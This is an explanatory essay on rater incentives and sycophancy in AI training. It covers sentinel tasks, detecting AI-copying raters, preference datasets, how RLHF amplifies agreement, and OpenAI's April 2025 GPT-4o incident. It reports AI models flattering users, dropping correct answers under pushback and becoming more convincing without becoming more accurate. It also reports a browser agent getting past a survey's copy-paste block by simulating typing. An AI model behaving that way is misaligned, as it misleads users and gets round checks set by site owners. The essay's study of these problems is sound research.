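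A rater who copies a model may score higher than an honest one. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, language models' labels agreed with human coders' labels about as well as the coders agreed with one another, and crowd workers agreed with the coders less than the models did. If a company paid those crowd workers for matching the coders, they would earn more by copying a model, and the company would be paying human wages for labels it could have generated itself.

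### Why better AI makes checking more expensive

Many companies openly give raters an AI model's suggested answer and ask them to catch its mistakes. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin and colleagues show why it gets harder to pay raters to do this as the model improves.

Suppose the AI is wrong with probability p, and the company pays R for each correct answer. A rater who accepts every suggestion expects to earn R(1 − p) per task. A rater who checks, and catches a share q of the errors, expects R(1 − p + pq). Checking therefore adds Rpq to the rater's pay. If it costs the rater c in effort, it is worth doing only when

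R ≥ c / (pq)

When p halves, the necessary payment doubles. The table uses the earlier example of a batch of 200 comparisons that takes $6 of extra effort to do carefully, or three cents per comparison. It assumes that a rater who checks catches every error.

| How often the AI is wrong | Payment per correct answer | Careful rater's pay per batch |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $0.15 | $30 |
| 5% | $0.60 | $120 |
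| 1% | $3.00 | $600 |
| 0.1% | $30.00 | $6,000 |

If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, a rater who never checks its answers would still collect about $594 of the $600, because nearly all the money is paid for answers the AI got right by itself.

The company could create the same incentive more cheaply by fining raters $3 for each error they miss, but pay can't be negative in the model. At an error rate of 0.1%, the fine would also have to be $30, which could wipe out a rater's earnings from the whole batch.

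Yin and colleagues also prove a more general result that covers gold questions and payment for agreement. Under any rule based only on accuracy, the pay needed to keep people checking grows without limit as the AI improves. If raters care only about average pay, it may grow much more slowly, in proportion to log(1/p). The proof assumes that one fixed rule must work at every level of AI accuracy, but a company that knows its AI's error rate could add gold questions as the AI gets better.

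Suppose a company pays raters a bonus for getting every gold question (one whose answer it already knows) right. With ten gold questions and an AI that is wrong 1% of the time, a rater who copies the AI passes 90% of the time, so the bonus must be about $63 to make checking the AI's answers worthwhile. With 100 gold questions, the copier passes only 37% of the time, and a bonus of $9.46 is enough. But the company then needs 100 known answers to check a batch of 200.

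The model also assumes that raters know how often the AI is wrong. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) examines what happens when workers misjudge an AI's ability. A rater who overestimates the AI will see even less reason to check.

### Planting mistakes for raters to find

Most gold questions are wasted on a copier because the AI gets them right. Yin and colleagues propose using tasks on which the company knows the answer and has made the AI's suggestion wrong. They call these sentinel tasks. If a share ρ of tasks are sentinels and the company pays a bonus b for each one corrected, checking is worthwhile when

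b ≥ c / (ρq)

The AI's error rate no longer matters. With ten sentinels in the batch of 200, the bonus has to be 60 cents per sentinel, so a careful rater earns $6 in bonuses and a copier earns none. The company also has to prepare the sentinels, and it learns nothing new from those ten answers.

The company can make a sentinel, a test task with a known mistake, by inserting a plausible mistake into a good suggestion or by reusing a real mistake that someone has already corrected. Real mistakes are harder to recognise as tests. If raters could recognise every sentinel before doing any work, they would check only those and the scheme would fail. Partial suspicion does less damage. If raters think an ordinary-looking task is only 80% as likely to be a sentinel as it really is, the company can compensate by raising the bonus from 60 to 75 cents.

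Yin and colleagues tested the scheme only in simulations, using data from an opinion survey, protein research and the US census, with simulated raters who worked as hard as the theory predicted. Their full method, which also chooses which items to send to raters, reached the same precision as the alternatives with about 80% less money on the survey data and about 70% less on the protein data. It still beat the alternatives on the survey data when the simulated raters put in only 25% to 75% of the predicted effort. This is good evidence that the statistics work, but not that real people would check more carefully.

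The scheme also works only if the company controls the AI that raters use. The company can't plant a mistake in a chatbot that a rater has open in another window. It could look for tasks that popular chatbots get wrong, but Yin and colleagues note that this may make the tasks unrepresentative. The company also can't plant mistakes in tasks that have no correct answer, as with many matters of taste.

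*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) proposes a bonus for decisions that people make independently of the AI. In its model, people may sensibly accept an AI's answer even when they would be more accurate alone, because the improvement isn't worth the effort. But a company would have to distinguish independent decisions from copied ones, and unless the bonus also required a correct answer, raters could earn it by overruling the AI at random.

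### Defences and their cost to honest raters

The easiest defence is a request not to use AI, which an honest rater can read in a few seconds. When Xu and Malkin tried this on Prolific, the share of suspected AI users fell from 8% to zero, but with 50 people in each group the difference could be chance. The request had a clearer effect on browser agents, AI systems that can fill in a web page by themselves. In tests in February 2026, Claude's agent completed the ordinary survey in 17 of 30 attempts, but refused every time when the survey included a request for human answers only. Perplexity's agent completed the ordinary survey 21 times and the version with the request 7 times. Google's agent refused both versions.

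Blocking copy and paste worked less well. On Mechanical Turk, Xu and Malkin estimated that at least 27.5% of participants may still have used AI. That is far below 83.7%, but they had to detect AI use with a different method. Another problem was that 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. Claude's agent got past the block by simulating typing. The block also inconveniences honest people who draft elsewhere, and Xu and Malkin recommend recording pastes instead of preventing them. Recording pastes means monitoring everyone, and it can't detect AI use when the rater only clicks.

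*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect raters who click on whichever response a language model chooses. The company has a language model make the same comparisons, then scores how far raters agree with one another beyond what the model's choices explain. Suppose honest raters chose the left-hand response in 70% of the comparisons where the model chose it. Within that group, a rater who copies the model matches an honest rater 70% of the time, whether their answers are to the same comparison or to different ones, so the copier scores zero. Two honest raters would match by chance on 58% of different comparisons, and they score above zero if they agree more often than that on the same one.

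Zhang and colleagues tested this on 10,461 real preference comparisons by replacing some raters with simulated cheats, who copied GPT-4, answered at random or mostly gave the most common answer. With their method, an original rater outscored a cheat about 85% of the time, compared with 65% to 70% with four other methods. Some original raters scored below the average cheat, perhaps because they had hard comparisons or were also cheating. The method works less well if raters use a different model from the company's. If a model made nearly the same choices as careful people, honest raters would score close to zero too.

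No detector is accurate enough to justify dismissing people automatically. If a detector catches 80% of AI users and wrongly flags 5% of honest raters, the share of flagged people who are honest depends on how many raters use AI. It is 42% if 8% use AI, as Xu and Malkin estimated for Prolific, and about 1% if 84% do.

Researchers already punish people on weaker evidence. Of the 44 researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey who had noticed AI-written answers, 17 rejected the submissions, 17 blocked workers and 7 withheld payment. The most common signs they relied on were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast work, but a fluent, experienced person can show either sign.

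Xu and Malkin paid everyone, including the people they suspected of cheating. An AI company could also pay raters the first time they are flagged, but leave the suspect answers out of its training data and have someone check their next batch by hand. Some cheats would get paid once, but honest raters wouldn't lose a week's wages because their good writing had been flagged.

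## Whether raters and users prefer agreement to correction

A rater who follows every rule and reads both responses carefully may still prefer the one that agrees with the user. If most raters share this preference, a company can't remove it by catching raters who cheat, and paying raters to agree with one another would reward it. Researchers have measured the preference in several ways and got quite different results, partly because agreeing with a user is often right.

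### When agreement is a fault

If 80% of users' claims were correct, raters who cared only about the truth would choose a response that agrees with the user over one that disagrees 80% of the time. To find out whether raters like flattery, researchers have to identify the wrong claims and look at what raters chose in those cases.

*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes three conditions for calling a response sycophantic. The user must reveal a belief, a preference or a view of themselves. The response must shift towards it, and the shift must make the response worse in some way that matters to the truth, such as leaving out a correction or a relevant alternative. Sympathy for somebody whose dog has died doesn't meet the third condition. These conditions are sensible, but Li and colleagues have tried them on only 48 examples, and people who apply them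 still have to decide how much criticism a response ought to contain.

The results depend heavily on the definition used. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran several tests on Tülu 3, a model with openly published training data. When a simulated user pushed back on its answers to maths and medical questions, the model abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one 46% of the time. When users described their opinions on politics, philosophy or language technology and asked which side the model took, it chose theirs 94% of the time. The opinion questions have no correct answers, so the second result shows that the model's stated views follow the user's, but not that it misled anyone.

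### Preferences in three public datasets

The idea that raters teach models to flatter owes much to a study of five AI assistants that Sharma and colleagues presented in 2024. They labelled response features in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of preference comparisons, and found that people tended to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. Many later papers repeated the explanation without testing it.

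Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested whether people prefer agreement to correction in three datasets. These were HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena (from the comparison site now called Arena), and Community Alignment (a newer collection from five countries). They had a language model find the conversations in which a user made a claim, judge whether each claim was valid, and score how agreeable each response was on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. This gave them 41,783 conversations. The table compares the response people preferred with one they rejected.

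| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Preferred response less agreeable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable response won 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. People with no preference would have chosen it 50% of the time.

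Much of this preference was for agreement with users who were right. The next table gives the same difference, in percentage points, for four kinds of claim.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, about morals or other people | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
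| Invalid, about morals or other people | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The most worrying Chatbot Arena result is in the last row, where people preferred the more agreeable response by 23.4 points even though the user's moral claim was wrong. In Community Alignment, people slightly preferred the less agreeable response in such cases.

That contrast is less certain than it looks. Bhattacharjee and colleagues include any group with more than 100 comparisons, and the margin of error for a group close to that minimum would be around 13 points. Each conversation was also labeled by its worst claim, and the average conversation contained at least two claims. A conversation in the "invalid" row may therefore consist mostly of valid claims, which a good response would accept.

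A second measure addresses this more directly because it counts agreement only when the claim called for a challenge. In 10.9% of Chatbot Arena pairs, only the preferred response agreed with such a claim, and in 8.8% only the rejected response did. The figures were 8.8% and 6.4% in HH-RLHF, and the two were almost equal in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also counted responses that challenged a user who was right. In Chatbot Arena, only the preferred response did this in 2.2% of pairs, and only the rejected response did in 6.3%.

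When only one of two responses wrongly agreed with the user, Arena voters chose it 55% of the time. When only one wrongly challenged the user, they rejected it 74% of the time. They seem to have disliked wrong challenges much more than they liked wrong agreement. That is reasonable, but it could still make a model sycophantic, because a model that can't distinguish users who are right from those who are wrong may learn from such votes that it is safer not to challenge anyone. In HH-RLHF the two preferences were about equally strong, at 58% and 59%.

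The real preferences may be stronger than these figures suggest, because random scoring errors tend to shrink a difference like this towards zero. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues repeated the scoring with two other language models, each gave the same result as the first (that one response was more agreeable, or that they tied) in only 54% to 61% of pairs. The overall difference was still positive in every dataset with all three models. But agreeable responses may also have been longer or better formatted, and the analysis doesn't show which of these features people were choosing.

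### Who judged and what they were asked

People on Chatbot Arena wrote their own prompts and voted for the response they preferred, much as an asker rated an answer. For HH-RLHF, crowd workers chose the more helpful response as if they had written the request themselves. For Community Alignment, people chose among four responses in a project designed to study differences in values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that this setting encouraged participants to judge by their values, whereas an Arena voter could just pick a favourite.

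Their explanation is plausible, but the datasets differ in other ways. In Community Alignment, 37% of the conversations involved users' beliefs about themselves, compared with 10% in Chatbot Arena and 13% in HH-RLHF. Language doesn't seem to be the reason, since the difference in the English part of Community Alignment was only 0.7 points. The four responses in Community Alignment may also have been more alike, which would produce more ties and a smaller difference. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the 52% figure excludes ties and is still lower than in the other datasets. Three of the paper's authors also helped to create Community Alignment, the dataset that looks best in the comparison.

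They also report that people in Community Alignment chose the single most agreeable of the four responses only 5.3% of the time. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because in many sets two or more responses would have tied for most agreeable. If a single response stood out in one set out of five, people choosing at random would pick it in 5% of all sets.

The small average in Community Alignment also combines opposite preferences. American participants preferred the more agreeable response by 10.1 points when users made false factual claims, but the less agreeable one by 14.2 points when users made contested claims about themselves. To learn how much its own instructions matter, a company could give the same pairs of responses to two randomly chosen groups of raters. It could ask one group which response they like and the other which serves the user better, then compare their choices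 on false claims.

### AI judges and user profiles

Raters aren't the only possible source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that three open models were on average about as sycophantic before preference training as after it. The paper also examined two other sources: the rubrics AI judges use and the information a chatbot has about its user.

For the first, they searched 3,602 values for those most likely to make an AI judge favour flattery, and chose 20, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They had Claude Opus write a rubric for each without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, using a judge that followed either one of these rubrics or one that favoured the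 opposite value.

After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to show the 20 values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests, compared with 36.9% for models trained to show the opposite values. The difference averaged 2.95 points and was in the same direction for all 20 values. A model trained with a neutral judge scored 37.9%, so emphasising a value added only about two points. But the gap between the values and their opposites had grown from 1.66 points at the halfway mark and was still growing when training stopped. Since the researchers picked values that they expected to cause trouble, the experiment shows that a well-meaning rubric can encourage sycophancy, but not how often it does. With 20 values chosen at random, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it.

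The user's profile had a larger effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages from invented users, each containing a claim that a good response would not simply accept. The models agreed inappropriately with about 22% of them. Putting a one-paragraph description of the user just before the message raised this rate by 6.97 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A description of someone else had little effect, so the models seem to have responded to what the profile said about the user, not just to the presence of one.

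The effect may be smaller in ordinary use, because real users have less consistent personalities than invented ones. Raters could also easily miss it, since comparing two responses to an anonymous prompt doesn't show how the model behaves when it has information about the user.

These two results measure changes in model behavior, while the preference data measure people's choices. A preference of 8.6 points among voters therefore isn't necessarily a bigger cause of sycophancy than a profile that adds 6.97 points.

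### Advice about personal conflicts

Many people ask chatbots for personal advice, where there is often no fact to check. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) define the term as protecting the user's self-image too much, for example by accepting a doubtful account of a quarrel. They examined 1,404 requests for personal advice in three preference datasets. The preferred responses offered more emotional validation and used more indirect language, such as "you might consider", but were no more likely to accept the user's assumptions or to avoid recommending real action. The people who chose them may therefore have been responding more to a kinder tone than to worse advice, though a sample this size could have missed a small difference in the advice itself.

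Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how flattering advice affects the people who receive it. In two experiments, participants imagined being someone who had asked a Reddit forum about a dispute and been blamed by its users. They then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In a third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that either took their side or opposed them.

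In all three, people who heard that they were right became more convinced of it and less willing to apologise or make amends. In the live conversations, their belief that they were in the right was about one point higher on a seven-point scale, and their willingness to repair the relationship was half a point lower.

Participants also liked the flattering advice more. The 2025 version of the study by Cheng, Lee and colleagues covers the live experiment and one of the other two, and gives detailed ratings. In the live experiment, people rated the flattering chatbot's responses 0.46 points higher for quality, on the same kind of scale. They also trusted it more and were 13% more willing to use it again. The margin of error on the quality ratings implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If so, a random rating from the flattered group would be higher than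 one from the other group about 59% of the time, counting ties as half, which happens to match how often the more agreeable response won in Chatbot Arena.

The live experiment has the problem described at the start of this section, because nobody knows who was at fault in the participants' quarrels. The researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous situations and instructed the opposing chatbot to treat the user's conduct as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so some people must have been told they were wrong when they weren't. Their low ratings may have been fair. The experiments with imagined disputes are better on this point, since the forum had already blamed the person asking. Flattery raised the quality ratings there too, by 0.64 points in the one such experiment that the 2025 version covers.

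### When a chatbot flatters more than usual

Those experiments compared a chatbot that agrees with the user to one that opposes them. A company adjusting its assistant would find it more useful to know whether people want more flattery than they already get. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested this with about 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, such as investing money, giving to a stranger and estimating a tax bill. Each person did ten tasks. They said which way they were leaning, then discussed some tasks with an ordinary chatbot and others with one given an extra instruction to make them feel confident in their leaning, and did the rest alone.

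Even for the ordinary chatbot, 62% of the arguments it raised supported the user's first inclination. With the extra instruction, the share rose to 77%. People liked the more flattering chatbot slightly less, rating it 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 points lower for enjoyment on a five-point scale. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for the same chatbot again, though this last result is only weakly significant. By comparison, they rated GPT-5.2, the newer of the two models in the experiment, 0.18 points more useful than GPT-4o.

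The ordinary chatbot also moved people away from their first inclinations. The gap between people who had leaned opposite ways was 0.22 standard deviations smaller after a conversation than without one. In a survey of 249 researchers, 82% had predicted it would grow. The chatbot flattered people but also told them things they hadn't considered, and they made smaller errors on questions with a correct answer. With the more flattering chatbot, the gap hardly changed.

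The results on ratings can be consistent with those of Cheng and colleagues if people want a chatbot to be on their side but tire of it when it overdoes this. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that AI companies may already have found the level users like best. The subject probably matters too, since it is easier to welcome a counterargument about a tax bill than about a quarrel with one's sister. Many of the tasks also paid a bonus for a good decision, which gave people a reason to want accurate advice. A rater who judges a response to somebody else's tax question has no such reason unless the company provides one.

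### Raters who miss the error

A rater who doesn't like flattery may still choose a wrong response because it is convincing. In 2024, Wen and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers to questions about long texts or programming problems. Training on human feedback made the models better at persuading people that their answers were correct, but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the texts and 18 for the programs.

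This can happen even when every rater wants to choose the correct response. Suppose one response is correct and the other is wrong but more persuasive. Raters who find the error choose the correct response, and those who miss it choose the wrong one 70% of the time. If raters find 40% of errors, they choose the wrong response 42% of the time. If better writing hides the errors so that raters find only 20%, they choose the wrong response 56% of the time, and the comparisons favour it.

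The newer experiments on flattery suggest that people are also poor at noticing when a chatbot is taking their side. In the 2025 version of their study, Cheng and colleagues report that people described the flattering chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the opposing one. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the more flattering chatbot made people more certain of their choices than the ordinary one did, but it seems to have improved their accuracy less. A company that asks users how confident an answer made them feel may therefore reward the less helpful assistant.

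More time, better sources or an expert should help raters who miss errors, but will do less for those who notice an error and still prefer the friendlier response. To find out which problem it has, a company could show raters a list of the errors in both responses and have them choose again. Raters who switch to the correct response had probably missed the error the first time.

### Tired or distressed raters

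The same person may also judge differently on different days. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that sustained stress changes which responses raters reward. A rater who has spent the morning labelling violent material might prefer a warm, reassuring response in the afternoon, even if a cooler one is more useful.

In their model, the probability that enters training is an average over the states that raters are in:

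average preference = Σ (share of judgements made in a state × preference in that state)

Suppose rested raters choose the reassuring response 50% of the time and strained raters choose it 70% of the time. If strained raters make 40% of the judgements, the average is 58%. Collecting more judgements under the same conditions would only measure the 58% more precisely. Agreement between raters wouldn't reveal the problem either if strain affects the choices of people who work the same shifts in the same way.

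So far this is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that most of the public evidence on strain comes from people who moderate harmful content, and much less is known about people who compare responses. A company could test the idea with its own records by having raters repeat a few comparisons at the beginning and end of a shift. It would need to randomise which comparisons came first, so that it didn't mistake a change in the material for a change in the rater.

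### How pay might change the preference

None of these experiments varied how raters were paid. Cheng and colleagues paid their participants a flat fee, and Conlon and Schwardmann offered everyone the same bonuses. We can't tell from their results whether raters whose income depends on a satisfaction rating or a reviewer's approval would choose agreeable responses more often than raters on flat pay. The evidence on yes-men gives some reason to expect that they would, but the students in Lyon changed their own opinions to please someone, which isn't quite the same as rewarding a machine for pleasing a user.

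A direct test would give every rater the same pairs of responses, similar in length, in which one response accepts a user's false claim and the other corrects it. The company would randomly assign raters to flat pay, a bonus based on users' satisfaction with the chosen response, or a bonus for matching an answer key written by fact-checkers. The test would also include pairs in which the user is right, because otherwise raters could earn the answer-key bonus by always choosing the response that contradicts the user.

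The test needn't be large. If raters on flat pay accept the false claim 30% of the time, about 350 independent comparisons in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 40%. The company would need more comparisons if each rater judged many pairs, because one person's choices tend to be similar.

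## How training turns rater bias into a sycophantic model

Training can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model, because it makes high-scoring responses more common and others rarer instead of reproducing raters' choices in proportion. Arena voters preferred wrong agreement by only 55% to 45%, but a model trained on such votes could still become strongly sycophantic.

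Sharma and colleagues looked for this effect in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), where they examined whether sycophancy rose as they optimised responses to suit a model of human preferences. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out mathematically when it should rise. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for this kind of training.)

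### From 55% of raters to 54% of responses

Shapira and colleagues start with a reward model fitted to raters' choices, usually with Bradley and Terry's formula. Training then changes the probability of each response according to its reward:

trained probability = original probability × e^(β × reward) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one, and β measures how strongly training optimises for reward. A weaker penalty for differing from the original model means a higher β. The formula is the exact solution to an idealised version of training, which real algorithms only approximate.

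Suppose a user makes a false claim, and the original model agrees with it 30% of the time and corrects it otherwise. When raters compare an agreeing response with a correction, they choose the agreeing one 55% of the time, so its reward is higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. Assume for simplicity that all agreeing responses earn the same reward, and that all corrections do too. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by (0.55/0.45)^β. With β at 5, the odds rise from 0.43 to 1.17, so the trained model agrees 54% of the time. If raters instead choose the agreeing response 62% of the time, the reward gap is 0.49 and the trained model agrees 83% of the time.

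| Raters who choose the agreeing response | Model agrees, β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 26% | 14% | 1% |
| 55% | 34% | 54% | 96% |
| 62% | 41% | 83% | Over 99% |

The first row shows that the same process helps the company if raters lean slightly towards corrections. The process also makes small measurement errors important. If a company tested its raters on 400 mixed pairs and found no preference, the margin of error would be about five points, so at β = 5 its model could agree with false claims from 14% to 54% of the time.

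### When agreement rises

In practice, some agreeing responses score much better than others. Shapira and colleagues' first theorem covers this case:

change in agreement = Cov(agreement, e^(β × reward)) / Z

Here agreement is 1 for a response that agrees with the false claim and 0 for one that doesn't, and the covariance is taken over the original model's responses. It is positive if agreeing responses tend to have higher values of e^(β × reward). The formula can also be written as

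p × (1 − p) × (m_agree − m_correct) / Z

where p is how often the original model agrees, and each m is the average of e^(β × reward) for one kind of response. In the worked example, this comes to 0.3 × 0.7 × (2.73 − 1) / 1.52, or 0.24, which is the rise from 30% to 54%.

Assuming equal rewards causes no error if rewards vary around their average in the same way for both kinds of response. It can cause an error if one kind includes more very high scores, because e^(β × reward) weights those scores very heavily when β is large.

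Because of the p × (1 − p) term, training changes little if the original model almost always corrects the claim. A model that initially agreed 1% of the time would reach about 3% under the conditions that take the other model to 54%, and about 10% under those that take it to 83%. A developer can therefore limit the damage from biased raters by making sure the model reliably rejects false claims before preference training begins.

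### Measuring the bias in raters

To connect the reward gap to raters, Shapira and colleagues define a measure of bias on mixed pairs:

B = average of ln(P / (1 − P))

where P is the share of raters who would choose the agreeing response in a particular pair. If Bradley and Terry's formula describes the raters exactly, B equals the difference in average reward between agreeing responses and corrections. With light training, sycophancy on a prompt then rises whenever B is positive. If the formula fits the raters less well, B has to exceed a margin that depends on the size of the error before the result is guaranteed.

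B can be negative even when raters usually prefer agreement. Suppose 90% of agreeing responses beat any correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of mixed pairs, but B is −0.09 because the lopsided defeats weigh heavily in B.

Training would make this model slightly less sycophantic only if it were light, with β below about 0.1. At β = 5 the model would agree 75% of the time, because training would remove the terrible agreeing responses and make the other agreeing responses more common. Shapira and colleagues also describe the reverse case, in which a few corrections with very high rewards become more common than the agreeing responses as β rises. A company should therefore check which kind of response gets its reward model's highest scores, as well as which kind scores better on average.

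Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why B might be positive. A rater may favour a supportive response without sharing the user's belief, or may share the user's misconception and mistake a correction for an error. The second should happen most often when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, as users do when they click a thumbs-up button. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that such data produce more sycophantic models than judgements by independent raters. They don't test this, but a company could by having a second person judge some of its users' comparisons.

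### Choosing the best of several responses

A developer can also use a reward model without training the assistant any further. In best-of-N selection, the assistant writes N responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. Shapira and colleagues show that

change in agreement = N × Cov(agreement, U^(N − 1))

where U is the share of the original model's responses that score no higher than this one. Only the order of the scores matters, so a tiny gap can have a large effect if it is consistent.

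When N is two, the original model from the worked example produces two responses that agree with the false claim 9% of the time, two that correct it 49% of the time, and one of each 42% of the time. If the reward model always scores the agreeing response higher, however small the gap, the selected response agrees 51% of the time. If the scores overlap so that the agreeing response wins only 55% of mixed pairs, the selected response agrees 32% of the time. The assumption of equal rewards makes a large difference here because, under it, a narrow majority of raters is enough to make the reward model favor the agreeing response in every mixed pair.

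### What public reward models preferred

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement. They used factual questions with a hesitant suggestion or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" added by a simulated user. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that prioritised accuracy, then scored all 128 with public reward models trained on human comparisons.

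The agreeing responses had a higher average score than the corrections on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. The reward models were small, with about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, and larger ones might recognise more errors.

The 30% to 40% figure may overstate the preference for agreement. The researchers got agreeing responses by telling a model to support the user's answer and not to acknowledge that it could be wrong, so the reward models may have given higher scores for the confident tone. In one version of the prompts they list, the user suggests the correct answer, and one of their examples asks for the model's favourite colour. If such prompts count towards the total, some of the agreement wasn't a fault.

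Shapira and colleagues then applied best-of-N selection to a different model's responses. A larger N made the selected responses more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model had favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others. The test is not very demanding, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and chose the responses, but it shows that the preference carried over from one model's writing to another's.

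They also found that a public model trained by reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the version it started from, but they compared only one pair of models. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang and colleagues found no average rise in sycophancy across three open models. The theory allows for either result, since the effect of training depends on whether sycophantic responses score higher than others.

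The experiment with AI judges' rubrics by Bhattacharjee and colleagues shows more clearly how the effect builds up. The gap between the supportive rubrics and their opposites was 0.34 points after 10 training steps, 1.07 after 250, and 2.95 at the end.

### A penalty for agreement

A company may be unable to find unbiased raters. Shapira and colleagues propose that it subtract a penalty, λ, from the reward of any response that agrees with a false claim:

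λ = max(0, ln(m_agree / m_correct) / β)

The amount subtracted, λ, is just large enough to stop agreement from rising above the original model's rate. The paper proves that, of all the ways to do this, subtracting λ keeps the model closest to the one that ordinary training would have produced, as measured by KL divergence (a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another). In the worked example, λ equals the reward gap, so subtracting 0.20 or 0.49 returns the model to agreeing 30% of the time.

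That is still a lot of agreement with a false claim. The penalty keeps training from making the model more sycophantic but doesn't reduce the sycophancy it started with. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would also take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues describe a single penalty for all false claims. This keeps average agreement steady, but agreement can still rise on some prompts and fall on others.

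They haven't trained a model with their penalty, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy by subtracting a similar signal during best-of-N selection.

The main practical difficulty for the company is identifying which claims are false and which responses agree with them. A detector may miss a response that endorses a claim softly, by leaving out the evidence against it. Suppose raters choose agreement in 62% of mixed pairs, and the company subtracts 0.49 from the reward for every agreeing response its detector catches. If the detector misses one in five, training makes the missed kind more common, until the model agrees 57% of the time and the detector misses about three quarters of its agreeing responses.

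If the company mistakes a true claim for a false one, penalizing agreement can make the model disagree with the claim too often. If agreeing and disagreeing responses would otherwise score equally, the same penalty would reduce the model's rate of agreement from 90% to 44%.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of two accounts it published of what had gone wrong, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

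OpenAI gave more detail in its second post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It trains its models on several reward signals with different weights, and for this update it added one based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. It also made changes to memory and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

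A change in weights could have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores corrections 0.3 points above agreement, and the thumbs signal scores agreement 0.5 points above corrections. If the thumbs signal has a fifth of the weight, corrections score 0.14 points higher overall, and with β at 5 the model from the worked example agrees with the false claim 18% of the time. If the thumbs signal has half the weight, agreement scores 0.10 points higher, and the model agrees with the claim 41% of the time.

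OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Neither account compares the update with a version trained without the thumbs signal, so we don't know how much of the sycophancy that signal caused.

The update had done well in OpenAI's automated pre-release tests, none of which tracked sycophancy, and in an A/B test with a small number of users. OpenAI judges A/B tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and by which responses users prefer, so this one measured much the same approval that the model had been trained to win. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users liked it.

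By Sunday 27 April the company could see something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that, according to four employees, people in the A/B test were more likely to come back daily to the new version. Three employees said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel to discuss the new version's sycophancy before the release. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's second account, in which the company says that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. The late-March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's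 chief executive, acknowledged that the last couple of updates had been sycophantic.

OpenAI promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. Its first account had also promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. That could help if people eventually tire of flattery or regret the advice they took. But if the company measures satisfaction by whether people return, it may reward sycophancy again, because people had returned more often to the sycophantic version.

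### User ratings after GPT-4o

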